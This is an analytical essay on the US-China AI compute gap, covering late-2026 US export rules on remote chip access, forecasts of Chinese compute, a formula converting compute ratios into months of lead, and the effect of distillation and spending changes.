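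The other comes from a Chinese official's speech, which a reader of the April article pointed out. The official said China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025, where one petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. An H100 performs about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic and two in 8-bit, so this is about 1.6 million H100e if the figure is for 16-bit and 800,000 if it is for 8-bit. ChinaTalk's total without rented chips is 1.8 million, reasonably close to the 16-bit figure. Epoch AI says 660,000 smuggled H100e would be roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million.

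### The American rules of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It applies to data centres anywhere abroad that give companies headquartered in China access to a "significant volume" of computing power. It also covers foreign companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese. Anyone supplying advanced American chips to such a data centre now needs a licence, and BIS will review each application individually.

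National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, equal to about 760 H100s. A provider can't stay under it by splitting the work among linked data centres, and renting through an intermediary also counts. If a data centre operator won't tell its chip supplier enough about its customers, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

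The rule also covers chips already in place. A data centre that was serving Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's new term for AI.)

A separate part of the rule targets smuggling. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. The exemption applies only if the exporter reports the shipments every month, so the rule's effect on smuggling depends partly on how accurate those reports are.

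Several gaps could limit the effect:

- Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users, don't need a licence. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest, and an inspector may find it hard to tell whether its rented chips are recommending videos or training a language model.
- The rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, according to ChinaTalk, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.
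- Middlemen might rent chips for Chinese customers in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The rule forbids this above the threshold, but BIS would have to find out about it.
- BIS had earlier supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. WilmerHale describes the rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority, which could give a data centre grounds to challenge it.

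Officials may also choose not to enforce the rule. BIS (2026) describes it as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. ChinaTalk became more doubtful about enforcement a week later, when President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during an unresolved scandal over diverted chips and espionage. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, considers a middle path more likely than either strong enforcement or trading the controls away in a deal with China.

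### Early effects on Chinese developers

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come late. Alibaba's chief executive said its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are all believed to have large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, which should soften the effect at first.

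Smaller developers have less protection from the new restrictions. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but Lin cites a Reuters report that the model was behind schedule and that the restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all its foreign compute could increase the time between major releases from about six months to more than a year. These companies also need new models to attract investors, so a long delay could leave them with less money for any remaining compute.

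It is too early to blame the rule for all of this. Existing providers can keep serving Chinese customers until February, and a model due in November should have finished most of its training before the rule appeared. American developers have also made distillation harder. Chan told Voice of America that the limits on distillation would probably affect some Chinese developers sooner than the loss of foreign compute, because they use the outputs of stronger models to refine their own between major releases. He expects the loss of compute to matter more for the large training runs behind their next flagship models.

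Some evidence suggests that providers didn't wait for the deadline. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report of spare data-centre capacity in Asia after the rules tightened. Investors also reacted quickly. Miller, in *The chip war's next battleground*, attributes a slump in Chinese AI stocks to the restrictions. But data centres with spare capacity could also be tempted to look for ways around the rule, because idle clusters earn no revenue. If they rent that capacity to American companies instead, American developers gain some of the compute that Chinese developers lose.

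### Forecasts for 2027 that came before the rules

IFP published its forecast of 8.8 million H100e in October, a month before the rule. Rented chips make up 2.8 million of that, or 32 per cent, and 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100e that IFP expected China to add in a year. The table shows what would remain if some sources stopped growing or disappeared. It uses ChinaTalk's figure for legal imports and IFP's share for smuggling to estimate how many American chips China already has at home.

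| China's compute in 2027 (H100e, arithmetic) | Rented | Smuggled and legally imported | Chinese-designed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's forecast | 2.8 million | 2.9 million | 3.1 million | 8.8 million |
| Renting stays at its 2026 level | 1.0 million | 2.9 million | 3.1 million | 7.0 million |
| Renting stops | None | 2.9 million | 3.1 million | 6.0 million |
| Renting stops and no more American chips arrive | None | 1.4 million | 3.1 million | 4.5 million |

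In the last case, China's total would be slightly lower than in 2026, even after another year of domestic production. About half of the supply that IFP projected for 2027 therefore depends on chips that the United States is trying to keep from Chinese developers. Complete enforcement is unlikely, so 6 to 7 million H100e is a better estimate if BIS refuses most licences for rented compute. If BIS grants most of them, the October forecast could still be about right.

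The amount of compute from Chinese-designed chips is also uncertain. To reach 3.1 million H100e, Chinese companies would have to produce about as much in 2027 as in 2026. Huawei may struggle to do that once its stock of foreign HBM runs out.

The older forecasts also predate the rule. Dean assumed that Chinese developers use half of the compute owned outside China and the United States. If they lost that access, they would have to rely on the four large Chinese companies' own chips, which he expected to be 8 per cent of the world total at the end of 2027, and his forecast of a 12 per cent share would be too high. Europe 2031 measures compute by where the data centres are, so its Chinese share needs less revision. Epoch AI's projections for Huawei don't need revising for the rule because they exclude rented chips.

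## From a compute gap to months of lead

If Chinese developers lose their rented chips, the ratio of American to Chinese compute will rise, and a forecaster needs a way to convert that ratio into months of lead. The forecaster also has to explain why Chinese models are only about half a year behind when the leading American developers already have more than ten times as much compute as many of their Chinese rivals.

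### A formula for the lead

Suppose the leader has R times as much effective compute as the follower, and both multiply their effective compute by g every year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, when g to the power t equals R. Solving for t and multiplying by 12 gives the lead in months:

**lead = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)**

If the leader has 16 times as much compute and both sides grow fourfold a year, the follower is 24 months behind, because 4 × 4 = 16. Doubling the ratio from 16 to 32 adds six months, the same as doubling it from 2 to 4. So when compute grows quickly, even a very large ratio produces a modest lead.

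The formula works only if both countries have equally good algorithms, grow at the same rate and put the same share of their compute into developing models. If they grow at different rates, the gap depends on whether one measures it looking back or looking forward. Looking back, it is the time since the best American model was as good as today's best Chinese one, and g is the American growth rate. Looking forward, it is the time China will need to match today's best American model, and g is the Chinese growth rate. With a ratio of 16, American growth of 13 times a year and Chinese growth of 8 times a year, the gap is 13 months looking back and 16 months looking forward. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, defines the gap as the time one country takes to develop the same capabilities as another. Published measurements mostly look back, since nobody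 has yet seen the Chinese models that will match today's American ones.

The length of the lead depends heavily on g. Dean's growth rate of 3.4 times a year counts only the leading company's chips. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, also for chips alone, imply growth of 4.4 times in 2025. Better algorithms raise g further. If chips grow 4.4 times and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, g is about 13. If new methods reach both countries, the follower can then reproduce last year's best model with far fewer chips than the leader used, which shortens the lead. A follower with a fifth of the leader's compute would be 16 months behind at Dean's rate but only 7.5 months behind if g were 13.

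### The Institute for Progress estimate

The most widely cited conversion comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP). According to ChinaTalk, IFP found that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. It calculated that this gap should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining lead of about 6.5 months matches the lag that 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives for China's best models across dozens of tests.

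In the formula, a ratio of 16 and a lead of 13 months imply that g is about 13. If g were 4.5, close to the growth in OpenAI's chips, the same ratio would give a lead of about 22 months. The table also shows how much extra effective compute, from distillation or anything else, Chinese labs would need to be only 6.5 months behind (arithmetic).

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lead from a 16-fold ratio | Extra effective compute needed for a 6.5-month lag |
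|---|---|---|
| 3.4 times | 27 months | 8 times |
| 4.5 times | 22 months | 7 times |
| 8 times | 16 months | 5 times |
| 13 times | 13 months | 4 times |

According to ChinaTalk, IFP worked from how AI capabilities have risen with compute in the past, so it may never have used a growth factor of 13. Such a method presumably estimates how much weaker a model would be with a sixteenth of the compute, and then how long American models took to improve by that amount. The result is equivalent to some value of g, but it relies on a historical trend. If algorithms or compute start to grow at a different speed, the same compute ratio will correspond to a different number of months.

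An earlier IFP report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), put the American advantage over China at about 10 to 1 and the lead at about eight months. It cited an estimate from the American AI industry that stopping distillation would add about seven more months. That gives a 15-month lead from a tenfold ratio, whereas the later estimate gets 13 months from a sixteenfold one. A single conversion can't produce both, since the larger ratio should give the longer lead. In the formula, the earlier report's figures imply that g is only about 6.

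Another part of the August report fits the higher growth rate better. Fist and colleagues thought that much tighter export controls could raise the ratio from 10 to well over 100, and that this, combined with an end to distillation, might extend the lead to over two years. The extra compute would have to contribute at least nine months of that lead. With g at 13, a tenfold increase in the ratio adds almost 11 months, which brings the lead to about 26 months.

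Other writers use slower growth. Astral Codex Ten treats a tenfold advantage as worth one to two years, which implies a g between about 3 and 10.

The August IFP ratio also compares countries, while the later one compares labs, although 80,000 Hours describes the 16-fold ratio as the advantage of the United States over China. IFP's own count of Chinese compute, set against an American stock of about 29 million H100e at the end of 2026, gives a national ratio of only about 6 to 1. With g at 13, that ratio would produce a lead of about eight and a half months, leaving little for distillation to explain. The lab ratio is better because labs train the models. But the case that China depends heavily on distillation is then no stronger than the estimate of how much compute individual labs have.

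### How much compute individual labs have

Those estimates are patchy. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. A sixteenth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would be about 106,000 H100 equivalents. Chinese start-ups also have little revenue to spend on renting more compute. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

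A ratio of 16 to 1 probably overstates ByteDance's disadvantage. The cluster that Oracle runs for it in Malaysia might have reached the equivalent of 625,000 H100s by the summer of 2026, more than a third of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025, although some of ByteDance's compute recommends videos and OpenAI has grown since. Yet the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index in November came from Moonshot, a much smaller company. Compute therefore doesn't determine the ranking within China, which is a reason to doubt that it determines the ranking between countries as neatly as the formula implies.

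Estimates for single models vary even more. Epoch AI publishes the number of arithmetic operations used to train many models and their scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training operations (trillion trillion) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 350 | 138.7 |
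| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 15 (speculative) | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

GPT-5 used about 16 times as much training compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, and Grok 4 used about 120 times as much. Yet Kimi scored only about two points below Grok 4, and their margins of error overlap. OpenAI's o3, released almost seven months before Kimi, scored slightly higher than Kimi. Epoch AI suspects that xAI's models, including Grok 4, were inefficient for their size, so the compute comparison with GPT-5 is probably fairer.

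These figures leave out experiments, so two labs with similar final runs can still have very different budgets.

Epoch AI guesses that the lead in capabilities has been fairly steady because the overall compute gap hasn't changed much. This is consistent with the formula, in which a constant compute ratio and a constant growth rate produce a constant lead. But Epoch AI has too little data on total budgets to confirm its guess, and the gap in training compute has grown somewhat.

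### How far behind Chinese models are

Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The gap looks slightly smaller on cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared open-weight models with closed ones on 70 narrow cyber tests. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. AISI compared models by openness rather than by country, but both of the open models it named are Chinese.

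Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, such as Claude Fable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, McGuire cites a joint assessment by the American and British governments that put Kimi K3 closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities.

| What the estimate compares | Gap |
|---|---|
| Chinese and American models on many tests since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
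| Chinese and open-weight models against the frontier (Fist and colleagues) | About 8 months |
| Open and closed models on cyber tasks, 2026 (AISI, quoted by Clark) | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3 and American models on cyber (Council on Foreign Relations) | About 6 months |
| Open-weight models against the frontier, September 2026 (Mozilla, cited by Tom's Hardware) | 3 to 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware) | 6 to 7 months |
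| Chinese models if new restrictions slow them (Tom's Hardware) | Up to 9 months |

The nine-month figure in the last row is a projection by Tom's Hardware that assumes limits on distillation will slow Chinese developers further, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the gap is already that large.

The measured gap is sometimes larger on private tests, whose questions are kept secret, than on public ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the questions can end up in its training data by accident. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, for example, was up to a year behind on private tests but only about four months behind on a broad public index. One model's results are too few to estimate how much larger the gap on private tests usually is.

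The date of a measurement can also change the gap by several months. If the gap is the age of the American models that the best Chinese model matches, it grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model comes out. Suppose a Chinese developer releases a major model every six months, roughly Moonshot's pace, and each one matches American models that are five months old. The gap is five months on the day of a release and almost 11 just before the next one, even though the developer isn't falling further behind from one release to the next. An average over several years, like Epoch AI's, is a better basis for a forecast than the gap on any one day.

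### Models that American companies have not released

Epoch AI dates models by their public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while ChinaTalk sees evidence that Chinese labs rush to release theirs. ChinaTalk gives a personal estimate that this difference adds two months to the American lead, which would bring Epoch AI's average to about nine months.

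The adjustment is a guess, but it affects the explanation for why China is so close behind. If compute alone would give the US a 13-month lead and the true lead is nine months, distillation and all other factors together have closed the gap by only four months. IFP's estimate of 6.5 months for distillation would then be too high, unless the compute advantage is worth more than 13 months or some other disadvantage is slowing Chinese labs.

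Whether a forecaster should add the two months depends on the purpose of the forecast. Customers, and Chinese developers who want to distil a model, can use only released ones. An American lab can also use its unreleased models in its own research, so its internal lead is the relevant one for forecasting who will build the next generation first.

### What distillation is worth

American developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. The method takes a lot of compute because many attempts fail. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms now spend more than half their compute on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A developer that distils can skip many failed attempts and train on another model's answers. Toner (2026) told the US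 Senate Judiciary Committee that finding or creating good training data is a major part of advanced AI research, and distillation is a way to generate such data in large amounts.

DeepSeek has shown how well distillation can work by training smaller models on 800,000 examples produced by its strongest one. One small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Smaller models learn less of what the stronger one can do. In Epoch AI's comparison, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent.

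How much compute distillation saves depends on the skill. In Epoch AI's analysis of these experiments, distillation reduced the compute needed by a factor of several on a test of science questions, and by a factor of a hundred or more on a mathematics test. The savings across a broad range of skills are probably smaller. The open model Olmo 3, whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, and Epoch AI treats that as an upper bound on distillation's contribution. It concludes that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

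That agrees fairly well with IFP. If g is 13, recovering 6.5 months is equivalent to having four times as much compute. A threefold saving would recover about five months, and a fivefold saving about seven and a half. But both organisations rely on the DeepSeek-R1 experiments, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Hindustan Times quotes an estimate by Saif Khan that the gap could almost double without distillation. Khan co-wrote IFP's August report, so his estimate isn't independent either.

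IFP's figures also fit together suspiciously well. If distillation explains the whole difference between 13 months and 6.5, then copied methods, efficiency and differences in how labs use their compute must have no net effect. More likely, several of these factors contribute, and either the estimate for distillation is too high or the lead from compute alone would be longer than 13 months. ChinaTalk leans slightly towards the second possibility and estimates that the lead would be 13 to 14 months if China had no help from American advances.

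There is better evidence that Chinese developers distil on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges between its Claude models and three Chinese developers, about 13 million of them with MiniMax. In September it reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. ChinaTalk attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, aimed at software engineering and long tasks. Epoch AI assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would make Alibaba's total about 1.5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples came to only about 4 billion tokens. The exchange counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the firms it accuses, and they measure how much data the firms collected, not how much their models improved.

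The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes evidence that doesn't depend on American AI companies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from universities into mainstream industry. Much of that work produces small models that are cheap to run in factories. The review shows that distillation is common, but gives little evidence of how much it has helped the best Chinese models.

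Some Chinese companies need distillation more than others. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent labs distill because they lack data, while large technology companies have plenty of their own. It noted that Anthropic had not caught the large companies distilling. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of doing so, which weakens that argument.

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. One report said he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, and another said he thought distillation could help ByteDance close the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. If the ban holds, ByteDance will be a useful test of how well a Chinese lab with plenty of compute can do without distillation.

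Distillation also can't fully replace compute. Fist and colleagues point out that a small model learns less from a much larger one, as the DeepSeek results suggest. If Chinese labs fell so far behind in compute that they had to train much smaller models than US labs, distillation would recover fewer months. A forecast that raises the compute ratio but still subtracts 6.5 months may therefore overstate the effect of distillation.

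### The new defences against distillation

American companies have started to make distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be harvesting answers. Anthropic also charges for requests that its model identifies as distillation and refuses. It says its measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but may cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI hired testers to try to recover hidden reasoning, and reports that their success rate fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent.

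Chinese developers still have ways around this. Resellers offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. When Claude writes code, it also has to show the customer which files it edits and which tests it runs. A Chinese lab can learn from those actions and check the code by running it. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese labs have gained most from American models in programming, and the new defences may protect that skill least.

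If IFP is right and the defences against distillation hold, the lead should grow from about 6.5 months towards 13. Measured by how long ago US models reached the current Chinese level, the lead can grow by at most one month per month, even if Chinese models stop improving altogether. Anthropic described its stronger defences in October 2026, so the full effect couldn't appear before spring 2027. Washington tightened the rules on rented chips at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell how much of any change in 2027 comes from the loss of distillation.

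### Copied methods, efficiency and serving

Chinese labs also copy methods, which can happen quickly. In an example from Epoch AI, a small academic team built a system similar to Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with about half the compute and little public information. It scored 80 per cent on a standard measure, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. Similarly, several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

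The formula already assumes that both sides have the same algorithms, so copying of this kind doesn't explain why the lead is shorter than the formula predicts. The follower is as far behind as its compute implies if methods spread instantly, and further behind if they spread slowly. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run. American labs also copy Chinese methods.

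Copying makes the lead shorter than the formula's figure only if it saves the follower work that the leader had to do. A Chinese lab can skip experiments that failed elsewhere, and it can buy training data and practice tasks for reinforcement learning months after American labs did, often at a much lower price. Epoch AI doubts that the savings are large, because MiniMax and Zhipu still spend heavily on experiments.

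Efficiency gains may not make up for China's smaller supply of compute either. A shortage of chips gives Chinese researchers a strong reason to look for ways to save compute, and they have found important ones, such as DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention. But DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American labs can use them too. American labs can also run more experiments and pay researchers more. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's salary at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It thinks labs with more compute are more likely to find new methods first, and notes that OpenAI and Google developed most of the ideas behind today's language models.

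The last explanation is that some Chinese labs put more of their compute into development because they serve fewer customers. Their service has often been poor. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in 2025 that Moonshot had acknowledged that Kimi K2 was very slow, and that DeepSeek had delayed a model to avoid similar trouble. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* says that DeepSeek also lacked the compute to offer V4 to many customers. Because these models are open-weight, other companies can run them on their own chips, which leaves the developer more compute for research.

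The effect is limited because leading AI companies already use more of their compute to develop models than to serve them, according to Fist and colleagues. If American labs put at least half of their compute into development, a Chinese lab that served no users could at most halve the effective ratio, from 16 to 8. With g at 13, that would shorten the lead by about three months. Alibaba probably gains nothing this way, since the former head of its Qwen team said existing commitments took up most of his team's compute. For Moonshot or DeepSeek, though, poor service could account for a month or two of the difference that IFP attributes to distillation.

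## How far the forecast lead moves when spending assumptions change

In the baseline figures from the Institute for Progress (IFP), leading US labs have 16 times the compute of leading Chinese labs. That gives the US a 13-month lead if effective compute grows 13-fold a year. Distillation halves the lead, the same effect as giving Chinese labs four times as many chips.

The table changes one assumption at a time, starting with the changes that most affect the lead with distillation. The results are arithmetic, not forecasts, and illustrate how sensitive the lead is to each assumption.

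| Assumption changed | Compute ratio | Lead from compute alone (months) | Lead with distillation (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 16 | 13.0 | 6.5 |
| China pools two-thirds of its compute in one project | 1.9 | 3.0 | None |
| Distillation ends | 16 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Effective compute grows 4.5 times a year, not 13 | 16 | 22.1 | 11.1 |
| Chinese compute doubles, or American compute halves | 8 | 9.7 | 3.2 |
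| American stock grows 1.875 times a year for three years, not 2.25 | 9.3 | 10.4 | 3.9 |
| China buys 3 million H200s | 9.7 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| Chinese labs lose a third of their compute when renting stops | 24 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| American companies add 30% less than planned for three years | 11.6 | 11.5 | 5.0 |
| China buys 1 million H200s | 13.1 | 12.1 | 5.6 |
| American companies add 30% less than planned for one year | 13.3 | 12.1 | 5.6 |

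The H200 rows are based on IFP's count of 4.6 million H100e in China in 2026 and on the assumption that the leading Chinese labs' compute grows in proportion to the country's. In the pooling row, the leading American lab is assumed to use a fifth of an American stock of 29 million H100e.

Because the formula uses logarithms, you can add the effects, in months, of several changes to the ratio. For example, a one-year American cut and the sale of 1 million H200s would together shorten the lead by about 1.8 months. Changing the growth rate instead scales the whole lead up or down.

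### Doubling Chinese compute and doubling Chinese spending

Doubling Chinese compute or halving American compute shortens the lead by 3.2 months at the baseline growth rate, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the two.

Most disagreements about spending are smaller than a factor of two. The 2027 forecasts put American spending at between 5.2 and 7.9 times Chinese spending, and moving from one end of that range to the other changes the lead by about two months. Depending on how ByteDance's unconfirmed plan is treated, the 2026 ratio is between about 5.5 and 7.5, which changes the lead by about a month and a half. Both estimates of the change in lead assume that the total stock of compute changes in proportion to spending, so they are upper limits on the effect of one year's budget.

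Doubling Chinese spending for a year would have a smaller effect than doubling Chinese compute, because a year's budget pays only for that year's chips. IFP expected China's stock to grow from 4.6 million H100e in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. If extra money doubled that increase, China would have 13 million, 48 per cent more than forecast, and the lead would shrink by 1.8 months.

It would also require another 4.2 million H100e. Chinese factories couldn't supply them, since Epoch AI's figures imply that all Chinese chipmakers together will produce only about 1.1 million in 2026. If the extra money could instead only double the 1.8 million H100e of growth that IFP expected in rented compute, the lead would shrink by 0.9 months. If the American rules of November 2026 also closed the rental market, Chinese companies would mostly be bidding against each other for the same chips, and the lead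 would hardly change that year.

Buyers with money find substitutes when chips are scarce. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 to use for AI. These cards are made for gaming and design, and they fall just under the limits in the export rules. Extra money can also pay for memory factories, researchers and training data, so it still helps when chips are scarce, but much of the benefit comes later.

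### A 30 per cent cut in American spending

If American companies planned to increase their stock of compute 2.25 times in a year, the growth rate in Dean's forecast for the world, a stock of 100 would become 225, an increase of 125. If they added 30 per cent less, or 87.5, they would finish with 187.5, which is 17 per cent below the plan. The ratio would fall from 16 to 13.3, and the lead would shrink by 0.9 months.

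This is a small effect for a very large cut. Moody's projects almost $1 trillion of capex for six American companies in 2027, so a 30 per cent cut would remove about $300 billion, nearly twice what it expects the leading Chinese technology companies to spend. The effect is small partly because chips from earlier years keep working, and partly because, as ChinaTalk also notes, each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last one.

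The calculation assumes that no one else gets the chips American companies don't buy. With an American stock of 29 million H100e at the start of the year, the cut would free about 11 million H100e for other customers. If a fifth of those reached Chinese developers through sales, smuggling or rental, China's 2027 stock would be about 25 per cent larger than in IFP's forecast, and the lead would shrink by another month. Unless export controls held, a cut in American spending could therefore narrow the lead more by making chips available to Chinese developers than by leaving American labs with fewer.

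A spending cut also differs from a pause in research, because chips keep arriving during a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that stops for some months and resumes with more compute than it had before, so it passes later milestones faster and makes up part of the delay. If a lab's research capacity doubles every year and it pauses for the first 12 months, it would reach a milestone planned for the end of the second year only about four months late (calculated from the paper's formula). A company that cut its chip orders would have less spare compute for catching up.

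The effect of a three-year cut depends on what companies cut. If they bought 30 per cent less each year than originally planned, their stock of compute would be 27 per cent below plan after three years, and the lead would shrink by 1.5 months. However long the cut lasted, the stock would never fall more than 30 per cent below plan, so the lead would shrink by at most 1.7 months.

The loss keeps growing if the cut lowers the stock's annual growth rate. If the stock grew by a factor of 1.875 a year instead of 2.25, companies would add about half as much compute in the third year as they had planned. Their stock would then be 42 per cent below plan, and the lead would be 2.6 months shorter, assuming baseline growth in effective compute.

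But effective compute would probably grow more slowly too. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measure progress by the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Researchers need compute for experiments to improve algorithms, and when experimental compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

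A test of one part of the model used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within each family use the same algorithms but differ in training compute. As the model predicts, a single slope on a logarithmic scale explained about 91 per cent of the variation in time horizon within the families. The test covered only two families, and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

The baseline growth of 13-fold a year is roughly 4.4-fold growth from chips multiplied by 3-fold growth from algorithms. If the American slowdown reduced the leading lab's chip growth from 4.4-fold to 3.7-fold a year, total growth would fall to about 9.5-fold a year under the Whitfill model. The remaining ratio of 9.3 would then equal a lead of 11.9 months instead of 10.4, restoring more than half of the lost lead.

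This doesn't mean that slower growth makes the United States stronger, because the American lab would have only 9.3 times as much compute as its rival instead of 16, and each month of its lead would contain less progress. The 11.9-month figure measures how long ago American models reached the current Chinese level. If Chinese chip growth didn't slow, China would need about 11 months to reach the current American level.

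### Which assumptions could change who leads

Pooling China's compute in a single project has the largest effect of any change in the table. IFP's ratio implies that a leading Chinese lab has about 8 per cent of the country's compute. The AI Futures Project's scenario puts two-thirds in a single project, more than eight times as much. That would cut the American lead due to compute alone from 13 months to three. Pooling a third of China's compute would cut it to about six months.

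If distillation were worth a factor of four, the formula would put the Chinese project ahead, which isn't believable because a developer can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet. Hindustan Times compares Chinese labs to a water-skier who can briefly move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. A pooled project could use distillation to get close to the American frontier, but would have to do its own research to pass it.

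An end to distillation comes next, with an effect of 6.5 months. It would double the lead in the table, but can't change which country is ahead. The growth rate of effective compute can't change that either. If effective compute grew 4.5 times a year instead of 13, the same compute ratio between the two labs would give a lead 70 per cent longer, but the lead would still be zero whenever they had equal compute.

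The changes that depend most directly on export policy are smaller. Selling 3 million H200s to China would shorten the lead by 2.3 months, but the January 2026 cap makes sales on that scale unlikely. Selling a million would shorten it by 0.9 months, or about 1.2 if making them also reduced American companies' supply by 1.7 million H100e. If Chinese labs lost their rented chips, the lead would grow by 1.1 months using IFP's count of China's compute, or by 1.9 if ChinaTalk is right that these chips are a third of what China can use to train its most advanced models.

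ChinaTalk's headline put the value of remote access at six months. In the formula, a six-month change would require Chinese labs to lose more than 70 per cent of their compute. A loss that large is possible for a start-up that rents nearly all its compute, but unlikely for Alibaba or ByteDance, which own large stocks of chips.

No single change in the table puts China ahead on compute alone. Pooling, 3 million H200s and a one-year American cut would together take just over 13 months off the US lead, enough to bring the leading projects level. All three would have to happen at about the same time, without American companies pooling their own compute.

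Changes in the other direction could make the lead much longer. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that cutting China off completely from American chips, models and chipmaking tools would produce a lead of years. If China could no longer rent compute or get more American chips, it would have about half the compute that IFP forecast for 2027. Ending distillation as well would bring the lead to about 16 months at the baseline growth rate, or 27 months if effective compute grew only 4.5-fold a year. A lead of years therefore depends on slower growth as well as strict controls.

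### A decisive period in 2027 and 2028, or in the early 2030s

Small differences in spending growth have little effect on the result by 2028, but they matter more over a decade, as the next table shows. The table assumes that the leading American lab starts with 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese lab, and that the Chinese lab's compute grows faster every year.

| Chinese growth advantage per year | Ratio after 5 years | Ratio after 10 years | Years until the labs are level |
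|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5 | 9.8 | 57 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 6.2 | 29 |
| 25% | 5.2 | 1.7 | 12 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.3 | 7 |

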